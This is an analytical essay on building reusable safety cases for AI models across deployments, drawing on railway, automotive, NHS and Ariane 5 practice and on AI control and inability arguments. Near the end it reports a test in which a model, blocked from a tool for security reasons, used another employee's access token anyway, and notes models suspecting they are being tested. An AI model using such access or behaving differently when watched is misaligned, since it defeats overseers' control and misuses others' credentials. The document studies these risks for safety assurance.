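# Reusing One Safety Argument About an AI Model Across Its Deployments

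## Safety cases, models and deployments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing did the same after disasters of their own, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The regulator sets a goal rather than design rules, and the people who build or run the system have to argue that they have met it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that there is little empirical evidence on whether this improves safety, though most practitioners think it does.

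AI developers have begun to publish early safety cases of their own, but a safety case covers "a stated use in a stated setting", and one AI model may have many uses and settings. It may be used in a public programming interface, a consumer chat product, the internal systems of many companies and a range of software agents that act with little supervision. Each of these is a different system in a different setting, so each needs its own safety case. Much of what those cases have to establish concerns the same model, so developers and their customers need to know how much of the argument they can reuse and what each customer still has to add.

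### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a parent wants to serve a bought birthday cake at a party where one child has a peanut allergy. The *claim* is that a slice of this cake will not set off the allergy. The *argument* is that only peanut could set it off, that the recipe contains none, and that the bakery keeps no peanuts that could leave traces in the cake. The *evidence* is the ingredient list, the labels on the bakery's supplies and a swab test of its worktops. The argument also needs an *assumption* that the evidence does not establish, namely that nobody will cut the cake with a knife that has peanut butter on it.

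Now the parent learns that the bakery changed its chocolate supplier last week and that nobody has read the new label. This is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument for it. Someone has to either resolve the doubt, in this case by reading the label, or openly accept that it remains.

Unlike a folder of test results, a safety case includes an argument. A clean swab means little until somebody explains why worktops matter and why one swab is enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch the same parts for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The evidence includes tests of dangerous capabilities and reports from red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. One assumption allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting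 and in the software that people build around the model. After that year, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

### One model, many safety cases

The model itself is a set of trained weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that turn an input into an output. A deployment surrounds those weights with a good deal else:

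- instructions, which the model receives before any user's request;
- safeguards, which block or detect harmful use, for instance by screening inputs and outputs or monitoring accounts;
- a scaffold, the software that splits up tasks, calls tools and feeds results back to the model;
- tools and permissions, which determine what the model's output can change;
- users and surroundings.

A *configuration* is the exact combination of model version, instructions, safeguards, scaffold, tools and permissions that somebody tested or that is in use. The line between model and deployment is not always clear. For example, refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is a safeguard, but it changes the weights, so its effects go wherever the weights go.

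Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that converts a driver's speech into commands that move a vehicle. They spoke thirty commands for highway, intersection and parking scenes into a laptop. One model refused an instruction to stop. An unnecessary refusal is a hazard in a moving car but only an annoyance in a chat window, where a developer might well accept a few to block harmful requests. Some models also took many seconds to answer, which is too slow for steering but hardly matters to someone drafting a letter. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but Feakins and colleagues do not use it to estimate how often they would occur on a road.

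A safety case changes with the deployment, even when the model's weights stay the same. It also depends on who is making it. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a component supplier's main claim is about the component's properties, a manufacturer's is about the intended use of the finished system, and an operating company's is about its own specific use.

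Anyone who wants to reuse a safety argument therefore has to know what it is about, and published cases can be vague on this. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Either boundary can be legitimate. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) treats the boundary as relative, since an agent with its scaffold and guardrails can become part of a larger system. But a customer who supplies a different scaffold needs to know whether the safety case counted the tested scaffold as part of the model.

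### Upstream and downstream safety

Two bodies of work are relevant here, and they developed separately. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) named them in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*.

Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering. The analyst starts with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate, then works back to the failures that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. The analyst must first know where the system will operate. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they begin work.

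Developers of general-purpose models mostly practise upstream safety. They test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyber-attack. They then retrain the model or add safeguards, largely without a particular use in mind. McDermid and colleagues knew of no proposed "underlying science" for this work comparable to the causal analysis of failures used downstream. They suggested capability evaluation and "evolutionary thinking" as a candidate, mainly to start a discussion.

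Upstream test results are hard to interpret without the deployment context. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals. McDermid and colleagues note that test jailbreaks succeed in tens of percent of attempts, while safety engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. How much this gap matters depends on what a successful jailbreak can lead to in a particular deployment, which upstream tests do not show. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly criticizes most evaluations for testing isolated prompts and replies without accounting for the interface or the user.

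Some critics deny that a model can be safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad ends. If they are right without exception, a safety argument about a model contains little that its deployments can reuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

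Habli and colleagues seem to offer the better approach. They agree that safety depends on context, and they point out that even a model with dangerous biological knowledge causes no harm without a person who has the intent and the resources to use it. But some behaviours, such as hiding a capability during testing or undermining oversight, are worrying in any setting. They advise establishing with high confidence that the model does not exhibit these behaviours, without labelling it "safe", and assessing the risk of harm once the deployment is known. On this view, a developer can reuse claims about a model's capabilities and behaviour across deployments, but cannot reuse a claim that the model is safe in the same way.

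Their picture of a complete safety case, which McDermid and colleagues also use, follows from this and has four layers. The top layer is an ethics argument that weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy. Beneath it, a system safety argument covers the whole system in its setting, including monitoring, backup components and human oversight. The two lower layers concern models. One covers models trained and tested for a particular purpose, and the other covers a general-purpose model, including its capability tests and guardrails. A system argument can rest directly on the general-purpose layer, or on a purpose-specific argument that draws on that layer.

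If a shipping company fine-tuned a language model to plan voyages for autonomous vessels, the general-purpose argument would cover the original model's capabilities. The purpose-specific argument would cover how accurately the tuned version plans routes, and the system argument would cover the vessel, its sensors and the people who can overrule the plan. The layers don't specify how to use results from one argument in the next, which McDermid and colleagues call a research problem. They suggest that upstream work might identify general ways in which models fail, such as poor performance on conditions unlike the training data, for downstream analysts to make specific. For a self-driving car, an analyst might ask whether differences between French and German road signs could lead to an unsafe path.

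### The logic of inheritance

The bakery cannot promise that the party will be safe. It can promise that if the box stays shut until the party, and if a clean knife cuts the cake, a slice will contain no peanut. A model-level argument, the part of a safety case that concerns the model and is meant to serve several deployments, has the same form:

- **Model-level argument:** if conditions A1, A2, …, An all hold, then P.
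- **Deployment argument:** A1, A2, …, An all hold here, so P holds here.
- **Still to argue:** every hazard in this deployment that P does not cover.

P is the *inherited claim*, which the deployment argument uses as a premise without proving it again. Each A is a *condition of use*, also called an "assumption of use" or "application condition" in engineering standards. To *discharge* a condition is to show with evidence that the deployment meets it.

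Engineers have a formal version of this, called a contract. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) describe a contract as a set of assumptions paired with a guarantee. One team can develop and assure a component against its contract without knowing the rest of the system, and the component delivers its guarantee in any environment that meets the assumptions. The contract only specifies what people have to argue. Experts in the relevant field must still supply the reasoning and evidence, which is most of the work for an AI model.

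A hypothetical bank wants an agent to pay its invoices. The developer's claim P is that the model cannot break into a computer network by itself. The conditions are that nobody has trained the model further (A1), that the scaffold is no more capable than the one the developer tested (A2) and that the agent has no tools beyond the tested set (A3). If the bank shows that all three hold, it may use P. It still has not shown that the agent won't pay a fraudulent invoice, pay a real one twice or email a customer's account details to a supplier. These hazards may well worry the bank most, and it must make its own argument about each.

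If the bank adds a tool that lets the agent run its own code, A3 fails, and the bank no longer has an argument for P. P may still be true, since the model may be as incapable of intrusion as before, but the bank must find another argument for it or do without one.

Another component can sometimes meet a condition. If the bank's access-control software guarantees that the agent can reach only a fixed list of tools, that guarantee may satisfy A3. The bank then has to show that the guarantee is at least as strong as the condition, for instance that the developer tested every tool on the list. McGeorge and Glomsrud write a small separate argument for each such link between a guarantee and a condition. When somebody replaces a component, only the new component and its links then need new work, and the argument for the surrounding system can stay the same.

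In practice none of these steps is certain, and the doubts accumulate. Suppose a deployer is 95% confident of each of five conditions. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and in the worst case it is 75%. There is also doubt about the model-level argument itself, which is seldom small for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, so the reasoning relies more on induction and statistics than on deduction from a design. Even if A1 to An all hold, P is therefore usually very probable rather than certain.

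### Arguing everything once, or afresh each time

At one extreme, a developer could try to argue once that its model is safe wherever anybody uses it. The setting in a safety case can be broad, and Buhl and colleagues expect many AI cases to cover open-ended use by large numbers of people. The developer must then either consider every use or assume the worst one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* gives the example of a flat electric motor for cars, on which one of its authors advised. The motor might drive each wheel separately, only the rear axle, or some mixture, and covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. The motor had only a few possible arrangements, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so a claim that it is safe everywhere will tend to be either too weak to help a particular customer or false in some deployment that nobody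 thought of.

At the other extreme, every deployer could write a full safety argument from scratch, which would take a great deal of labour. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and they were only checking an argument others had written. At that rate, review alone would take 33 person-years for a hundred deployments.

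Even a deployer with the money might not be able to make a full safety case alone. Feakins and colleagues point out that companies building on a general-purpose model have no say over its training data or training decisions and see little of its technical specification. They can test the model's behaviour from outside, but cannot reconstruct what the developer knows about how it came to behave that way. The developer does not know what permissions a customer will grant the model, or who will be standing next to a robot that runs it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which they could use in building their own. They report that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

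## How other industries reuse a component's safety argument

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling equipment, has detailed rules for what one safety case may take from another. CENELEC, the responsible committee, approved a new edition on 20 April 2026. According to BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British printing, the previous edition remains available until 31 May 2029. The new edition's main changes concern cybersecurity, engineering tools and trials of new equipment. The clauses on generic and specific safety cases keep their old headings. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch printing of the previous edition, gives those clauses in full.

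### Three safety cases for one railway signal

An interlocking is the system that stops signallers from setting up conflicting train movements. It might keep a signal at red until the points ahead have locked into position, for example. A supplier may sell much the same interlocking to dozens of stations, and may use the same signal hardware in several kinds of interlocking. EN 50129 therefore has three kinds of safety case:

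- A *generic product safety case* covers a component that could serve many kinds of application, such as the device that operates a signal.
- A *generic application safety case* covers a class of applications, such as interlockings for similar stations. It also covers the process by which engineers will adapt the system to each site.
- A *specific application safety case* covers one installation, including its detailed design and the equipment on the ground.

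The standard illustrates all three with one component. A supplier makes a generic signal actuator, a generic interlocking uses the actuator, and "station #4" uses the interlocking. The station's safety case can refer to the two generic cases and their independent assessments instead of repeating them. For contrast, the standard describes a railway line with an interlocking and train control system developed only for that line. That line's safety case has no generic cases to refer to, so it must contain the whole safety argument.

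Station #4 still needs a good deal of evidence of its own. The generic software contains no map of the station, so engineers have to enter which points lead to which platform and which signals protect them. An error in this data could send a train onto an occupied track even if the software is perfect. NEN therefore requires evidence that the data describes the real railway accurately, that the correct data reached the installed equipment, and that the installation matches its design. Somebody must also justify the process of adapting the generic system. If the supplier does so in the generic application case, the engineers for each station only have to show that they followed the process.

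The two generic cases are also the only ones that can carry over from one authority to another. The 2024 draft in CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) defines "cross-acceptance" as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. Both editions intend cross-acceptance for generic products and generic applications, and the earlier edition expressly rules it out for specific applications. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, makes the same distinction in its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*. An applicant may refer to generic cases to avoid repeating work, but only an application-specific case can support permission to put the equipment into service.

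Under the 2018 edition, however, railways accept a generic application together with the first specific application that uses it. If that first installation has to go through trials in service, the generic cases are updated with the results, so the reusable argument gets part of its evidence from a real deployment.

### How conditions pass from one case to the next

EN 50129 calls conditions of use "safety-related application conditions". The supplier must link each one to at least one hazard and name who must deal with it, such as the application engineer, the operator or the maintainer. Whoever receives a condition must close it with evidence or pass it on, in whole or in part, to someone further along. Conditions that matter throughout the system's life end up with the people who run and maintain it.

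The standard does not give the actuator's conditions, so the ones below are hypothetical. Suppose the product case includes the claim that the actuator will never show green without a valid command.

| Condition | In the generic interlocking case | In the case for station #4 |
|---|---|---|
| The actuator must stay below 60 °C. | The supplier provides a cabinet that achieves this if the outside air stays below 40 °C, and passes on the rest. | Engineers use weather records to show that the outside air stays below 40 °C. |
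| Only a controller with its own safety approval may send commands. | The interlocking is such a controller, so the supplier closes the condition. | Nothing remains to show. |
| A technician must test the red lamp every six months. | The supplier passes this on unchanged. | The station gives the task to its maintenance contractor. |
| The track data must match the real track. | The supplier adds this condition, which the actuator did not need. | Engineers test every route on site. |

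If station #4 were in a desert where the air reached 45 °C, the first condition would fail. The actuator might still work, but the station's engineers could not use the claim about green signals until they had cooled the cabinet or obtained new evidence about the actuator.

The link to a hazard is a check on the list. If nobody can identify a hazard that would follow from breaking a rule, NEN concludes that either the rule is not a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. NEN also warns that more generic systems usually need more conditions, because their designers know less about how people will use them. A long list takes a lot of work to go through, and it can contain conditions that nobody can meet, that the recipient cannot understand, or that someone has wrongly marked as done. *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) likewise treats the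 choice of conditions as a balance between their relevance to safety and the burden they put on users.

Suppliers can also use a condition to avoid fixing a fault. *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019), by two signalling practitioners, describes an interlocking with a minor error in its calculation of approach distances. The project left the error in the generic application and required signallers to remember to cancel a route manually only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. This restriction stayed in place for a long time. Weits and Stanghellini say that they have simplified their examples and perhaps distorted them, so this example illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

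### Components designed before the car exists

Car manufacturers buy many components from suppliers who do not know which car will use them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop such a component as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes safety requirements and a setting for the component, designs and tests it against them, and documents the assumptions. The integrator, usually the car manufacturer or a larger supplier, then checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If an assumption does not hold, the integrator can change the vehicle, ask for a change to the component, or analyse the difference and show that it does not matter.

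A hypothetical brake-pedal sensor shows why the check is necessary. Its supplier assumes that the car's controller will respond to a fault report within 20 milliseconds. If the controller in a new model takes 50 milliseconds, the car may brake wrongly even though the sensor works as designed. The supplier could not have found this problem by testing the sensor more thoroughly.

General industrial equipment has a similar arrangement under IEC 61508, the standard from which many sectors, including the railways, derive their own. A supplier who claims that a component complies with the standard must provide a *safety manual*. The manual identifies the exact version of the component and describes what it does, how it can fail, how often its hardware is likely to fail, and the limits on its use. The integrator needs these details to calculate whether the complete safety function is reliable enough.

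Suppliers of ordinary machinery pass on conditions in a similar way. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety conditions* gives users of an electric drive unit mandatory requirements for installation, external safety controllers, startup and operation. The manufacturer of a machine that uses the drive must also carry out a risk assessment for that particular machine. The drive's safety functions count only as parts of a larger safety function that the manufacturer has to design.

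McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of analysing components out of context, and they use the flat electric motor described earlier as their example. The hazards depend on how a manufacturer arranges the motors. If a motor that drives a single wheel suddenly brakes, it can pull the car to one side. The same fault in a motor that drives a whole axle slows the wheels on both sides. A supplier who wants to cover every arrangement has to analyse each one, including some that manufacturers may never build. McDermid and colleagues draw on one project and report no measurements, but their reasoning applies to any component whose hazards depend on how it is used.

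The motor's supplier could avoid this problem by following the railway's middle tier and limiting its claim to motors that drive the rear axle of passenger cars below a certain weight. It would then have one arrangement to analyse, and every manufacturer of such cars could use the result. A manufacturer who wanted a motor in each wheel would need another safety case, so the supplier would lose some customers, but it would be able to finish its argument.

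This works only if the members of a class have the same hazards. Stations on one railway follow common signalling principles, which the generic application case can describe once. Classes are harder to define for a language model, because the same task can carry different hazards. When a model summarises a company's internal documents, a mistake about holiday rules is a nuisance, but a mistake about a chemical plant's shutdown procedure could injure someone. A developer might do better to define the class by what depends on the summary and who checks it.

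### Paired safety cases in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the product, such as a hospital trust. Each organisation must keep a log of hazards, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer. The manufacturer gives its report to the hospital, which uses it to prepare its own. Because the system has only two tiers, the hospital has to adapt the manufacturer's argument about the product directly to its own wards, staff and computer systems.

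The division applies to *ambient scribes*, products that listen to a consultation and use a language model to draft the clinical note. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England expects suppliers to meet DCB0129 and the organisations that use the products to meet DCB0160. It also warns that a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to count as a medical device, which brings separate legal duties. NHS England has been reviewing the two standards, so suppliers and hospitals should check which versions are in force before relying on them.

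Suppose a scribe sometimes leaves a patient's allergy out of the note. The manufacturer can measure how often this happens in test consultations, improve the product, and display the draft next to the transcript so that omissions are easier to spot. The manufacturer's safety case will probably still depend on a clinician reading the draft before it enters the patient's record. Only the hospital can show that its clinicians do this at the end of a busy clinic, for instance by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings. The hospital also has to consider hazards the manufacturer may never have seen, such as a local records system that cuts off long notes.

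The scribe's manufacturer may have bought the language model from another company. In that case, the paired standards cover the finished product and its use in the hospital, but they do not by themselves give the manufacturer a safety case for the model. The manufacturer has to treat the model as a bought-in part, and most of its evidence about the model may come from its own tests.

### The software that Ariane 5 inherited

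On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software from Ariane 4, an older, very successful rocket.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One part of it aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for a while after lift-off, because earlier rockets had needed it to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that had worked well.

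During the alignment calculation, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error if they grew too large, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They left this one and two others unprotected because they reasoned that all three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down.

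The rocket's backup unit had identical hardware and software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed primary unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. Duplication protects against a random fault in one unit, but both of these units contained the same mistaken assumption.

Several checks could have found the problem:

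- **The specification.** The partners agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the requirements for the reused system, so nobody had to compare the old limit with the new flight path.
- **The supplier's tests.** The supplier tested the unit without simulating Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory.
- **The system tests.** Engineers tested the rocket's flight control with simulated outputs in place of the real inertial units, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified.
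- **The reviews.** The reasoning behind the three unprotected variables was buried in a mass of documents, with no reference to it in the source code. The reviewers did not notice that it depended on Ariane 4's trajectory.

After the loss, investigators ran the software with Ariane 5's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. A realistic test was therefore possible before launch, but people had decided they did not need one, partly because of Ariane 4's good record.

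In railway terms, "horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range" was a condition of use. EN 50129 would have required whoever wrote it to link it to a hazard and name a recipient, who would then have had to show that Ariane 5 met it. This might well have saved the rocket, since the engineers knew they were relying on a limit. A list of such conditions gives less protection against assumptions that people don't notice they are making.

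### Where language models differ

These methods suit components with a fixed specification, known ways of failing and a slow pace of change. Language models may lack all three.

CENELEC defines a railway safety case as a demonstration that a product meets specified safety requirements. An engineer can state what a signal actuator must do for every valid command and test whether it does so. Nobody can write a comparable specification for every request that people might make of a language model. Developers can specify narrower properties, such as never sending a payment without approval, but the component an integrator receives may still do more than its documents describe.

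EN 50129 does have rules for bought-in equipment that its users do not fully understand. They cover items for which nobody has a complete, deterministic account of how they function and whose makers did not follow the standard. Commercial operating systems and network switches are among the examples, and a language model would fit the description too. NEN requires the integrator to obtain a minimum of information, including the equipment's functions, interfaces, failure rate and conditions of use. The integrator then identifies the dangerous ways in which the equipment could fail, as seen from outside. For each of these, there are three ways to proceed:

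- show that the failure cannot credibly occur;
- provide a complete safety demonstration for the equipment;
- have something outside the equipment counter the failure and force a safe state in time.

A company using a language model will often have to choose protection outside the model, because it can seldom show that a harmful answer is impossible and lacks the access needed for a complete demonstration. For the bank whose agent pays invoices, separate software could hold any payment to a new account until an employee approves it. This works because leaving an invoice unpaid is reasonably safe. An assistant that advises a caller during a medical emergency has no such easy option, because silence could also do harm.

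The required failure rate is another difficulty. If engineers cannot trace a dangerous failure to particular parts of the equipment, the standard requires them to count the full failure rate against the safety target. They may be able to estimate that rate for a switch from hardware data and past use, but a language model's error rate can change with the subject, the wording of a request, or a user's determination to mislead it. A rate measured in one set of tests may therefore be a poor estimate for a customer whose users ask different questions.

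Railway engineers also protect their safety cases by changing their systems slowly. Weits and Stanghellini report that any change after the independent assessment invalidates a signalling safety case, unless the team restarts the assessment or shows that the change is insignificant. Since it is hard to tell which changes are insignificant, teams tend to leave an approved version alone and save improvements for later. For purchased equipment, EN 50129 requires a strategy for dealing with product changes and suggests switching off automatic updates.

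A company that runs its own copy of a model's weights can do the same, but one that reaches the model through the developer's servers may have to accept a new version when the developer retires the old one. This approach is becoming hard to maintain even on the railways, because security patches need to arrive much faster than signalling updates usually do. Weits and Stanghellini suggest managing security separately from safety so that patches are not delayed. That separation is harder to keep for a language model, because retraining the model to resist a new jailbreak may also change how it answers ordinary requests.

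## Choosing a model-level claim that can be reused

The developer of a language model has to choose something definite to promise, much as the supplier of a railway signal can promise that the signal will never show green without a valid command. This choice affects who can use the promise. A claim about the weights can be reused wherever those weights are deployed, while a claim about classifiers on the developer's servers helps only customers whose requests pass through those servers. Similarly, a claim about an agent in a sealed-off network helps only people who run the agent in a similar network.

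Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds. They illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- *Inability*: the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: the robber is in jail. The system might cause the harm if it were free to act, but other measures prevent it.
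- *Trustworthiness*: the robber does not steal. The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- *Deference*: the head of the security company says the diamond is secure. An AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the system safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more powerful. They wrote for developers deciding whether to release their own systems, but each argument's requirements also indicate how far a customer could reuse it.

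### What a model cannot do

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot break into a computer network by itself, as in the example of the bank's invoice agent. On the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, the argument has six steps:

1. A red team lists the ways in which the model, or someone using it, could break into a network if nothing restrained it.
2. The team designs safe *proxy tasks*, such as finding a weakness in a login system from a description. A model that fails these should also be unable to carry out the real attacks.
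3. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, and the model still fails.
4. The developer argues that this training would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
5. The developer argues that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The developer argues that the red team is about as good at finding methods of attack as real attackers would be.

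The red team assumes that nothing restrains the model, so a customer with weaker monitoring or access controls than the developer can still use the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues also require that nobody can steal the weights for control and trustworthiness arguments. They do not list this as a general requirement for inability arguments, because the red team already assumes that anyone can have the weights. Google DeepMind's case about scheming is also an inability argument.

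The bank example's conditions on further training and scaffolds still apply. To leave some room for both, Clymer and colleagues recommend a *margin of safety*. The developer tests easier versions of the proxy tasks and shows that the model fails well short of the dangerous level. For example, a model that cannot spot a weakness even when told which file to read is far from producing a working attack, so a customer can use a somewhat better scaffold than the tested one and still rely on the claim. If the model spots weaknesses easily and fails only at exploiting them, the margin is narrow and the claim covers little beyond the tested configuration.

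The developer could instead watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one made it dangerous. This works only while the developer controls the weights. It cannot take back weights it has published, so a claim about an open-weight model needs a wider margin from the start.

Inability claims become harder to support as models improve. Clymer and colleagues reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself financially on the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of one model, reports that the model passed the threshold on all but one of a set of research tasks. Because of this result, Anthropic no longer relies on the set to rule out the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran the model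 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. From all the available evidence, METR still judged it likely that the model could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

If a model cannot do something, a less capable model presumably can't either. Anthropic used this reasoning about AI research for the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but had to assess Mythos 5 directly because it had no stronger model to compare it with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which came out three weeks later, again notes that the company already has more capable models.

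The reasoning holds only if the stronger model is also stronger at the task in question, which a newer version number doesn't guarantee. Anthropic tested how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.8 achieved a 33-fold speedup, while the older Opus 4.7 achieved a 51-fold one. Opus 4.8 tended to stop after a single round of improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

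### What safeguards and controls prevent

A classifier that screens requests for help with hacking runs beside the model, usually on the developer's servers. Customers who reach the model through those servers can use a claim about the classifier, but customers who run the same weights on their own machines can't, because the classifier doesn't come with the weights. A developer that offers both kinds of access should make separate arguments for the classifier and the weights.

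Refusal training changes the model's weights, so both customers receive its effects. It is less durable than an inability, however, because the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer, and a jailbreak or further training may bring it out.

Control arguments assume, more pessimistically, that the model or some of its users will follow their best available plan for causing harm. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a second model, the watchdog, checks an agent's actions, and a red team tries to get harmful actions past it. The developer also has to show that the watchdog is reliable and that nobody can steal the weights and run the agent without it.

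Much of this depends on an organisation's people and equipment. Suppose a developer uses this arrangement for its own coding agents, and one of its engineers examines every alert within ten minutes. The bank can buy the same agent and watchdog, but if its staff read the alerts only once a week, the developer's conclusion doesn't apply. The bank may be able to reuse the measured detection rate if fraudulent payments resemble the actions in the tests, but it has to arrange its own response to alerts and argue that this response is fast enough.

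Control arguments may also weaken as models improve. They assume that the red team's best attack is an upper limit on what the model could do. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which deals with AI systems that might deceive or pressure their developer's staff, argues that this assumption becomes hard to justify once a system is about as skilled as human experts.

### What a model would not do

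A well-supported trustworthiness claim would be very useful to customers. If a model reliably followed its developer's rules, every deployment of the unmodified weights would benefit, including those where the model had dangerous abilities and little supervision.

To make such a claim, a developer defines a *safety property*, such as never seriously disobeying the developer's rules, and looks for violations in a wide range of situations. It then has to argue that the property will still hold in use. Clymer and colleagues identify two main obstacles. One is the rare input that leads to terrible behaviour but never appears in testing. The other is *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the situations in the tests and those in use. A model might resist a few hours of jailbreak attempts by testers but fail against the much greater effort of its users. Its behaviour might change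 gradually during long tasks. It might also behave well only until it has a realistic chance of getting away with misbehaviour.

Each new deployment is likely to bring some distribution shift. A test of a payment agent may last an hour, while the bank's agent works through thousands of invoices over months. Clymer and colleagues suggest widening deployment in small steps so that developers notice a rise in isolated failures. Small steps give less protection against many copies failing together, which may happen without earlier signs. Reuse increases this risk because a hundred customers running the same weights can all be hit by the same fault, much as Ariane 5's two inertial units were.

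Anthropic ran about 2,900 automated investigations of Mythos 5, in which other AI models set up situations and looked for bad conduct. The model rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. In one investigation, though, it was working as a coding agent and found that a tool had been blocked for security reasons. It came across another employee's access token, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. The model often suspected that it was being tested, sometimes without writing this down, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic considers it unlikely that this undermined its overall conclusions, partly because it saw little worrying behaviour when its own staff used the model.

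These results support a claim that serious misconduct is rare in situations like those Anthropic tested, but not a claim that the model is trustworthy everywhere. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected that cautious trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would need fundamental research advances. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* also ties a system's reliability to the deployment conditions in its safety case, so even a good trustworthiness argument would come with conditions of use.

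Deferring to an AI adviser's judgement about a model requires a further argument that the adviser is trustworthy. The adviser's verdict also depends on the information it had about the deployment, so the bank could reuse the evidence that the adviser is credible but would need a new verdict on its own payment system. Clymer and colleagues thought the AI systems of 2024 fell far short of the required credibility.

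### Can any safety claim belong to a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harmful part of a phishing email is usually the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the email doesn't have access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make the same argument about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are also ordinary questions about biology. In each case, whether the output is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have, so most of the defences have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

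This is a serious objection to claims that a model will refuse harmful requests. Models have become better at using the context they do have. Anthropic found that when a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, the model declined the later requests because of what the user had assembled through the earlier ones. But a user could ask for each part in a separate conversation or from a different model.

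Anthropic's treatment of cybersecurity also fits the objection. The classifiers on Fable 5 block many requests that could serve either attack or defence, so some legitimate defenders lose access along with attackers. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without those blocks to vetted organisations that protect critical software. People have to do this vetting because the model can't verify who is asking.

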